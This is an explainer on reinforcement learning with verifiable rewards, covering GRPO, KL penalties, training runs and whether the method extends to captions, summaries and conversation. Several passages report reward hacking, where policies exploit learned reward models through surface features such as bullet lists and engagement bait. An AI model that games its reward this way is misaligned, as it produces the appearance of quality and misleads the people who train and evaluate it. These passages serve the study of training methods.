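# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards beyond mathematics and code

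## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks where a program can check the result. The model writes several answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right ones more probable. Developers first used RLVR at scale for mathematics, where the program compares a final number with a known one, and for code, where it runs tests. They used it to train the "reasoning models" of late 2024 and 2025, and it now takes a large share of the computing power used to train new models. But most of what people ask language models to do can't be checked this way. A photograph has many good captions, a report has many good summaries, and no program can sort the good ones from the rest. Researchers are trying to extend RLVR to these open-ended tasks,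 and their success depends mostly on what they use in place of the check.

### The policy, the reward and the loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over outputs for any prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy and is usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

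In RLVR, the reward is a number that a verifier assigns to a finished output. The verifier is a program that tests whether the output meets a stated condition, and the reward is verifiable because the result of that test does not depend on anyone's taste. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The reasoning can take any form, but the final answer must be in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting, so that a short script can find it and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the code and tests whether the tenth number is 55.

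In each training cycle, the policy produces several answers to each of many questions, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters. The cycle often repeats with the same questions. Lambert notes that a run may go over the same few items hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes one or two passes. The model doesn't need to see worked solutions, but it must already succeed occasionally, because only answers it produces can earn a reward. This is probably part of why the method became widely used only with the stronger base models of about 2024.

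### One step of GRPO

A common algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For example, a prompt might ask for the sum 38 + 47 + 56, and the current policy might give the correct answer, 141, about a quarter of the time. One GRPO step on this prompt works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of eight answers.
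2. The verifier compares each with 141. Two match, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, 2/8 = 0.25. That leaves 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right answer now stands at +1.73 and a wrong one at −0.58.
5. It changes the parameters slightly, so that the two right answers become more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, with a push in proportion to these numbers.

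The number that comes out of the division is the advantage. For output $i$ in a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the only reward comes at the end, every token in an output gets the same advantage. An unnecessary step on the way to 141 therefore gets as much credit as the necessary addition, and only training on many samples can distinguish useful steps from unnecessary ones.

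*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) works out the formula for pass/fail rewards. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, a right answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With two of eight answers right, that is +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. With six right, it is +0.58 and −1.73. Each right answer therefore gets more weight than each wrong one on hard questions, and the reverse is true on easy questions. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its models of that name, describes a filter that drops such groups from the batch.

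Subtracting the mean gives the algorithm a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on this prompt. The standard algorithm before GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute needed for training. GRPO removes the second network but needs extra samples, 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*.

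This arithmetic does not depend on where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, a network that scores outputs, and its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Developers can therefore use the same method for captions or conversation once they have a way to score the outputs.

### The objective and the KL penalty

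*Tulu 3* (2024), the work that gave the method its name, states the aim of training as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output and $v$ the verifier's reward, so the first term is the policy's average reward. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$. The KL divergence compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning, by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that were improbable under the reference model.

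In *Tulu 3*, a correct answer earned a reward of 10, and the final 8-billion-parameter model used a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose training has made a correct answer 100 times as probable as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.23, which is small compared with the reward of 10. A change in style that shifts probability by the same amount incurs the same penalty, but earns no reward to offset it. The penalty is meant to preserve what the model could already do, and when the Tulu 3 team lowered it, average scores across all benchmarks typically fell.

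GRPO puts the advantages in the place of the raw reward. For one prompt it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping keeps one batch from moving the policy too far. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a right answer stops pulling once it is 20% more probable than when the policy wrote it.

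Developers have loosened the KL penalty over time. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set it at 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, and the objective in *MiMo-V2.6* has no KL term. Developers who trust their verifiers may see less need to hold the policy near its starting point. It is much less clear that they could safely do this with a reward they trusted less.

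### How it differs from fine-tuning and from human feedback

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers written by people or a stronger model, raising the probability of each answer token by token. This works well for format and for tasks with good examples to copy. But the model learns to resemble the examples, and training gives no credit to a different answer that is just as good. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that go into solving a problem, so training on them may hold back a model's reasoning. RLVR needs an answer key or a test rather than example solutions.

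Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned text predictors into chat assistants. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, people compare outputs, developers train a reward model to predict which output people prefer, and PPO then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The training loop and objective are the same as in RLVR, except that the reward model's score replaces $v$. A reward model can score anything, including an explanation of opportunity cost, which is Lambert's example of a request with no definitive correct answer. But its score is only a prediction of what people prefer, and the policy can find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in R1's reasoning training because it had seen this reward hacking in large runs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes fine-tuning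 as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste with a learned judge, and RLVR as teaching judgment with a program.

### From Tulu 3 to the runs of 2026

Rewarding a model for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers had tried versions of it on language models in 2022 and 2023. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI released Tulu 3, an open recipe for the later stages of training. Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, recalls that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The final name fits code better, because many different programs can be correct and the verifier checks them with tests rather than against a single true answer.

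The Tulu 3 team trained with PPO on 29,946 prompts: school word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 43.7% on the competition set MATH, and from 64.4 to 64.8 on average over all benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1, and applied the same idea to a stronger base model with a longer run. For R1-Zero, the experimental first version, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model without fine-tuning it first, using 32 questions and 16 outputs per question in each step, for 10,400 steps. The model received one reward for a correct answer or passing test cases, and another for putting its reasoning between the right tags. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics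 competition for secondary-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was used as the final answer. The outputs grew longer during training, and the model began to recheck its work and try alternatives, although neither reward was for doing so.

R1-Zero also produced output that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it performed poorly outside reasoning tasks, such as in writing. For the final R1, DeepSeek added rounds of fine-tuning and, for general requests, reward models trained on preferences. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

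By late 2026, reinforcement learning had become the larger part of training for some models. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts reinforcement learning at about 5% of pretraining GPU-hours for R1, and at more than 1.7 times pretraining GPU-hours for Beam, a model from October 2026. GPU-hours exaggerate the shift somewhat, since reinforcement learning spends much of its time sampling. The big runs now use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks, over roughly a million environments. Much of this training is now for agents that edit code or operate other programs, so an environment includes a task, the software the model acts in, and the checks that score the result.

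Each training step for *MiMo-V2.6* covers 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger model, whose score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek instead uses GRPO to train separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other domains, and finally trains one model to match the output distributions of more than ten of them. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, a language model grades the outputs using written criteria.

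### Why mathematics and code suit it

Kyars's rule of thumb in *What is RLVR?*, another online reference book, is that the more verifiable a task is, the more training can improve it. Mathematics and code are among the most verifiable tasks, partly because computers can check the answers quickly. R1-Zero's training run produced more than five million outputs, far more than human graders could mark, but a computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one almost instantly.

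The check also gives the same output the same verdict every time, so differences in verdicts within a group reflect the outputs rather than inconsistent grading. Xiaomi ruled out a language model as judge for its cybersecurity tasks, where an agent must trigger a particular known bug, because such a judge returned different verdicts on the same input from run to run. Xiaomi instead uses a verifier that compares the type and location of the crash with a recorded report.

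In mathematics and code, the verifier also checks something close to what the user wants. If a user asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the verifier checks whether the answer is 77, which is exactly what the user wants to know. Tests for a program are slightly less direct because they only sample the behaviour the user wants, but running a program is still a far better way to tell whether it works than judging how it reads.

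Finally, an output rarely passes by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds about one time in a thousand, and a policy that keeps earning the reward on new problems has almost certainly found a way to work out the answers. On yes-or-no questions, half of all guesses would earn the reward, so training would reinforce a lot of bad reasoning along with the good.

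Verifiers of this kind still make mistakes. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, has three tests per task, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a wrong program that passes such a weak suite will pass it every time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used answer-matchers varied by 41 points, mostly because they handle white space differently. Xiaomi has a second agent review four attempts at each of its coding tasks and flags the task for repair when the reviewer and the tests disagree.

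## The case for extending it to open-ended tasks

The argument for using RLVR on writing, summarising and conversation rests on four claims:

- Training on checked outputs can take a model further than imitating examples.
- Much of what people ask language models to do has no answer key.
- Skill gained on tasks with an answer key does not carry over to writing and conversation.
- The usual substitute for an answer key, a learned preference score, is opaque and easy to exploit.

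Anyone who accepts all four claims has good reason to look for new ways to check open-ended outputs. But most of them need qualifying, and the best experiment on carry-over also found that an ordinary reward model greatly improved conversation.

### Does reinforcement learning go further than imitation?

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that human examples cap the performance of a model trained to copy them, whereas a model rewarded only for right answers can find its own methods. The best-known evidence is R1-Zero's improvement on AIME without any worked solutions to copy. However, DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model had already seen a lot of step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning may have picked out good methods the model had already learned rather than finding new ones.

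Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods directly, and their title became a slogan (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and "east", and the test required "left" and "right". These are the results for the text versions of both tasks:

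| Test under changed rules | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation (single steps) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

A navigation score near zero suggests that the fine-tuned model kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. Fine-tuning was still useful as a first stage, because it made the output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

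Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar gap with ordinary mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same questions by either reinforcement learning or imitation, then tested it on four benchmarks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 45.7 to 53.2. Imitating a stronger model's long reasoning lowered it to 21.1, and imitating that stronger model's shorter answers lowered it to 29.0.

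Later work has weakened the slogan considerably. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same base model on about 20,000 long worked solutions. They also saw weak transfer after one pass over the data, with losses on some benchmarks. After eight passes the model had recovered and surpassed its starting point, for example rising from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Weaker models gained much less, and the trained models became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

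Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to an unfair comparison in which reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each question while fine-tuning saw one correct solution. When they gave fine-tuning as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including the wrong ones, it matched reinforcement learning on general reasoning, and it did better with a mixture of sources. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise found that plain fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning with the right data.

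However, 90% of the data in the best mixture in Hou and colleagues' experiment came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning passed on what that model had learned, but producing the data still required reinforcement learning. The result therefore supports a narrower claim, that imitation can generalise when good examples are plentiful and reinforcement learning is most valuable when they are scarce. People and stronger models can supply plenty of decent captions and summaries, so the case for using a reward on these tasks is that developers want outputs better than those examples.

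### Requests without an answer key

Many requests have no answer that a program can mark. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, cite essay outlines, meal plans, emails and to-do lists. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, sorted 5,000 chat prompts by subject and found that only 4.4% were about mathematics and statistics, compared with 24.0% about technology and computing, 13.3% about the arts and entertainment, and 10.6% about food, travel and lifestyle. The prompts include a request for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong and one from a teacher who needs help with a science project.

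These shares are only a rough guide to what people want, since the prompts come from UltraFeedback, a dataset assembled from several older collections. Some prompts have checkable parts. Tests could probably check answers to some of the computing requests, and one prompt asks for a worked numerical example of a statistical method.

Developers can also create answer keys where none existed. General-Reasoner, a 2025 project, collected 230,000 questions with reference answers from fields such as physics, economics and history, and used a small language model to check whether final answers matched the references. This extends RLVR well beyond mathematics, but only to questions with a definite answer. Turning a request for help with a science project into such a question would lose most of what the teacher wanted.

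An answer key may not be enough either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many parallel attempts at it in a simulator that resets to the same state each time. His main example is computer use, where an agent operates websites and applications. Success is easy to check, for instance by whether an item was ordered, yet progress has been much slower than in coding. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Developers can build copies of websites for agents to practise on, but this takes a lot of labour.

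Patel thinks this matters because models need so many attempts to learn. Other tasks are harder to repeat than computer use. Building a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election has a clear outcome, but that outcome may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times to see which decision made the difference. GRPO in particular requires repeated attempts at the same prompt.

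Captioning and summarising have the opposite problem. They are very grindable, because a policy can easily write a thousand captions for the same photograph, but they lack a way to check the results. By Patel's standard, they are more promising targets than many tasks with obvious winners and losers. Conversation is harder, because the user's next message depends on the last reply and a developer can't rewind a real user to try a different one.

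Patel also describes why AI companies might not need to extend the method at all. Patel says they are betting that training on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skill that works on everything else. Patel calls this an open empirical question and doubts it will happen, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. That is weak evidence, as Patel partly admits, and it concerns length rather than subject matter. Patel would rather have models learn from their work after release than develop better rewards for writing.

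### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually change the prompts and the reward at the same time, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. Their main runs all started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no instruction training, and made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts using PPO without a KL penalty. Each run took about three hours on eight GPUs. The prompts came from three pools:

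- **Math:** competition problems with known answers.
- **Web:** questions with reference answers from many fields, mostly science and engineering. These are General-Reasoner's questions.
- **Chat:** the UltraFeedback requests, which have no reference answers.

In the verifier runs, a program checked the answers to Math prompts, and General-Reasoner's small language model checked the answers to Web prompts. In the other runs, Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer.

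The evaluation covered five benchmarks in mathematics and science, two in coding and two with open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval 2, a model judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the length-corrected percentage of wins. Arena-Hard uses an older GPT-4 as the baseline. The table shows the two open-ended benchmarks alongside two verifiable ones, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

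| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier (a model) | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, 230,000 prompts (General-Reasoner) | Verifier (a model) | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
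| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half Math, half Chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The models trained with a verifier scored only 29.9 (Math) and 35.1 (Web) on AlpacaEval 2. General-Reasoner had trained on 46 times as many prompts and did no better. The Math run with a verifier levelled off early, reaching 27.2 after five passes and gaining less than three points in the next ten. Over the same ten passes, the Web run with a verifier rose from 27.6 to 35.1, and the Chat run with the reward model rose from 42.4 to 61.2. A longer Web run might therefore have gained a little more, but General-Reasoner's score is good evidence that more verifiable training of the same kind won't by itself make a model much better at open-ended requests.

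Training with the reward model on math prompts reached only 34.3 in the table, so replacing the verifier wasn't enough. The large gains came from combining the reward model with prompts that leave room for better and worse answers. This was ordinary RLHF with a public reward model, without any new kind of verification, so anyone who cites the experiment as a reason to extend RLVR should also explain why developers shouldn't simply use a reward model.

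The Chat run also nearly matched the Math run on mathematics, even though few of its prompts were mathematical. Training on just a thousand Chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4. These quick gains probably come from bringing out abilities the base model already had, so the experiment provides little evidence about long runs such as R1-Zero's. Training with the verifier still worked slightly better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME against 11.7%.

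Mixing the methods worked fairly well. When Yin and colleagues trained a model first on Math with the verifier and then on Chat with the reward model, it scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. In the reverse order, the Math stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2.

All the open-ended scores come from model judges, which have their own biases. When Yin and colleagues replaced the main judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval 2 scores fell to 8.9 and 11.4 for the two verifier runs and 21.9 for the Chat run. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap shrank from at least 26 points to at least 10. The Chat model also wrote longer answers. On Arena-Hard, it scored 77.0 after correction for length and formatting, against 62.8 for the Math model with a verifier. The ranking therefore looks solid, but the size of the advantage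 depends a lot on the judge.

Other work supports this. In tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, SimpleRL-Zoo, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval 2. The same base model scored 54.0 when they trained it on chat prompts with a reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a stage of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning raised AlpacaEval 2 from 50.1 to 55.8 but lowered Arena-Hard from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage, which added preference rewards, raised AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3.

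### How much does transfer?

Some gains from training on mathematics do carry over to other tasks. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics with a verifier raised AlpacaEval 2 from 4.3 to 29.9, a large gain for a model trained without conversation data. Huan and colleagues also found gains on other reasoning tasks, such as coding and planning, where their model's average rose from 30.2 to 51.0 (calculated from the four scores; the paper prints 60.0). Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics alone, and its average over twelve general reasoning tasks rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

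But some of this is probably just a base model learning to answer in a usable form. In the Hou experiment, the base model scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would give on ten-option questions, and 45.7 after training. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it that much about law and biology. Yin and colleagues' base model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% after the Math run with a verifier. A model that has learned to stop will win many more comparisons, even if its writing hasn't improved.

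Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and the results support this reading. The model started at 20.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and reached about 23 after verifier training on either pool of prompts, compared with 35.1 after training with the reward model on Chat prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model showed the same pattern as the smaller one, rising from 14.2 to 35.6 with the verifier on Math prompts and to 63.6 with the reward model on Chat prompts.

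Huan and colleagues' "non-reasoning" tasks have answers that a program can score, so improvement on them isn't evidence of better essays or conversations. Even with such tasks, most of the more than 20 public reasoning models they examined failed to transfer their gains in mathematics to other areas, although those trained with reinforcement learning did better than the fine-tuned ones.

Transfer between open-ended tasks may be easier. 机器之心's *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that, with one method, training on summaries improved creative writing and vice versa. If this holds more widely, developers might need good rewards for only a few open-ended tasks.

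These experiments don't settle whether the companies' bet is right. The controlled studies used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues didn't let their models reason at length before answering. Verifiable training on a far larger and more varied set of tasks could transfer better. So far, the direct evidence is that verifiable training helps a base model become a passable assistant but adds little after that.

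### The trouble with learned preference scores

If a reward model works this well, the case for something else depends on its weaknesses. *Writing-Zero* (2025) notes that mainstream RLHF still mostly uses Bradley–Terry reward models for tasks without a verifier. Such a model gives each output $y$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training fits the scores so that the probability of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

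$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. The score is a single number, so a developer can't tell whether an answer leads by two points because it is more accurate or because it is longer and has tidier headings, and the policy earns the same reward either way.

DeepSeek trained the reward model for R1's general requests on preferences from another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. It asked for each judgment four times with the order of the answers shuffled, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Even with these precautions, it limited training on preference rewards to 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a model-based reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and names writing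 as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

Results also depend heavily on the quality of the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues started with a Llama-3.1-8B model that averaged 11.5 on three chat benchmarks, and trained it in the same way with different reward models. Its average rose to only 14.8 with ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, but to 35.4 with their default and 39.0 with a newer version. But with the newer version, accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 to 47.7. They also found signs of reward hacking. Models that answered directly tended to overuse surface features such as bullet lists, while models that reasoned first showed subtler patterns such as engagement bait.

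The best reply is that reward models have produced real improvements anyway. In Bhaskar and colleagues' human evaluation, their 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the gains aren't limited to scores from model judges. Yin and colleagues got most of the improvement even with reward models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, scoring about 54 on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly over 80 on Arena-Hard. They used no KL penalty, and the open-ended scores were still rising when training stopped.

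However, that was after only 60 training iterations, and DeepSeek's concern was about runs of hundreds of steps or more. Both findings can be true if reward models work well enough in short runs but fail in long ones. A new reward for open-ended tasks therefore has to either beat an off-the-shelf reward model in a short run or keep working in longer ones.

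## What counts as correct in a caption, a summary or a conversation

A verifier tests a condition that somebody wrote down, so its verdict shows what an answer got right, unlike a reward model's score. A verifier's usefulness for captions, summaries and conversations therefore depends on which conditions a program can test, and on how fully those conditions cover what the designers want from an output.

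### Five kinds of task

A correctness check is a function $c(x,y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Ideally, it would pass every acceptable output and no others. How close a program can come to this depends on the task:

- **One right answer.** The primes below 20 add up to 77, and any other number is wrong.
- **Many equivalent right answers.** 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, and countless different programs sort a list correctly. A program can still mark such answers, but it has to recognise equivalent forms or test what the answer does.
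- **A checkable part of a larger whole.** A party invitation should give the right date and address. A program can check both, but a rude invitation with the right date and address would pass.
- **Better and worse, with no right answer.** Most guests may prefer one wedding speech to another, but there is no point at which a speech becomes correct. Any pass mark is somebody's choice.
- **Quality that depends on who is asking.** A short explanation of mortgages may suit a first-time buyer and be useless to a banker. If both send the same prompt, no function of the prompt and the output can give the right verdict for both of them.

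RLVR was first developed on tasks with one right answer or many equivalent ones, and even there checkers can fail to recognise equivalent answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. It also reports that rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Captions, summaries and conversations are harder still to judge because, although some parts can be checked, the rest of their quality is a matter of degree or depends on the reader.

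### Verifiable, objective, repeatable and agreed on

Four properties are easy to confuse. A condition is verifiable if a program or another fixed procedure can decide whether an output meets it. It is objective if the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A verdict is repeatable if the same output gets it every time, and raters agree on it if they reach it separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a criterion verifiable if evaluators can apply it independently and reproducibly, which is closer to "repeatable" here.

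A condition can be objective without being verifiable. Whether the man in a photograph is the father of the boy beside him is a matter of fact, but no one can determine it from the photograph.

A verifiable check can also use an answer key that records people's preferences. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from preference datasets and trained a policy to name the better one, A or B. A program can check the letter without error, but the key is only a preference label. The policy practised choosing responses rather than writing them, and its own responses became so short that the team added a reward model's score to the training.

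Repeatable verdicts can be wrong every time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that model judges agreed with themselves more than human judges agreed with each other. But their agreement with experts on summaries reached 0.726 at best, for factual consistency, and was sometimes negative for fluency. (On this scale, Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.)

Raw agreement can also mislead. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 for 86% of 1,600 summaries. A program that always printed 5 would match the experts 86% of the time, but a model would learn nothing from its scores, since every output in a group would get the same reward. Two LLM judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, matched the experts on only 13% and 25% of the summaries. Their unrounded scores still weakly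 agreed with the experts' ranking of the summaries, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.30, so they would be more useful for training than the program that always printed 5.

### A caption, a summary and a reply

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a yellow raincoat handing a paper bag to a boy across a fruit stall. It is raining, and a handwritten sign reads "Closing for good on Saturday". Here are three true captions:

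- For a blind visitor to a web page: "A woman in a yellow raincoat hands a paper bag to a boy across a fruit stall in the rain."
- For a picture editor searching an archive: "Street market, fruit stall, rain, two people, handwritten sign."
- For readers of the local newspaper: "A boy at the market's fruit stall, which closes for good on Saturday."

If somebody has listed what the photograph shows, a program can check the colour of the coat, the number of people and the wording of the sign, as well as the caption's length. Some researchers turn such facts into questions and test whether a reader can answer them from the caption. But these checks can't determine whether the caption should mention the closure. For the newspaper, the closure is the whole story, while the picture editor may only need to know that there is a sign. If the three captions were swapped, they would all still be true,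 but most would serve their readers badly. Naming the reader in the prompt would let the check take the reader into account, but somebody would still have to decide what a picture editor needs.

Suppose a council reports on a year of free buses. Passenger numbers rose by 18%. The scheme cost £2.1 million, £400,000 over budget, and most of the new passengers used to walk. One summary of the report reads, "Free buses raised passenger numbers by 18% in a year." Another reads, "The free-bus scheme ran £400,000 over budget, and most new passengers used to walk."

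A program can check that every figure in a summary appears in the report, and a model can check that the report supports each sentence. Two summaries of a report on a transport scheme can pass both checks, yet one makes the scheme look like a success and the other like a waste of money, because they include different facts. A developer could require every summary of this report to mention both passengers and cost, and a program could enforce that, but the developer would then have decided in advance what matters.

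OpenAI hired people to compare summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Its instructions listed six qualities, including accuracy, concision and whether the summary captured the essence of the post. OpenAI ranked these roughly by importance but warned that there were no firm rules for trading one off against another.

In the conversation, a student writes late at night that she has failed her exams again, hasn't told her parents and can't see the point of carrying on. The reply acknowledges her shame, asks directly whether she is thinking about suicide, gives a crisis line number and suggests that she call a friend that night. A program can check that the number is real and, if it knows where she lives, that it is right for her country. A model can check whether the reply asks about suicide and avoids harmful advice. Neither can check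 what she does afterwards, such as whether she calls the crisis line or tells anyone over the following year.

Whether she got help is fairly objective, but the answer comes long after the training step that needed it. One outcome also can't show what would have happened after a different reply. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports similar points from psychiatrists. One said telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said the same response might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater has to imagine the person receiving it.

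### Checks that can only reject

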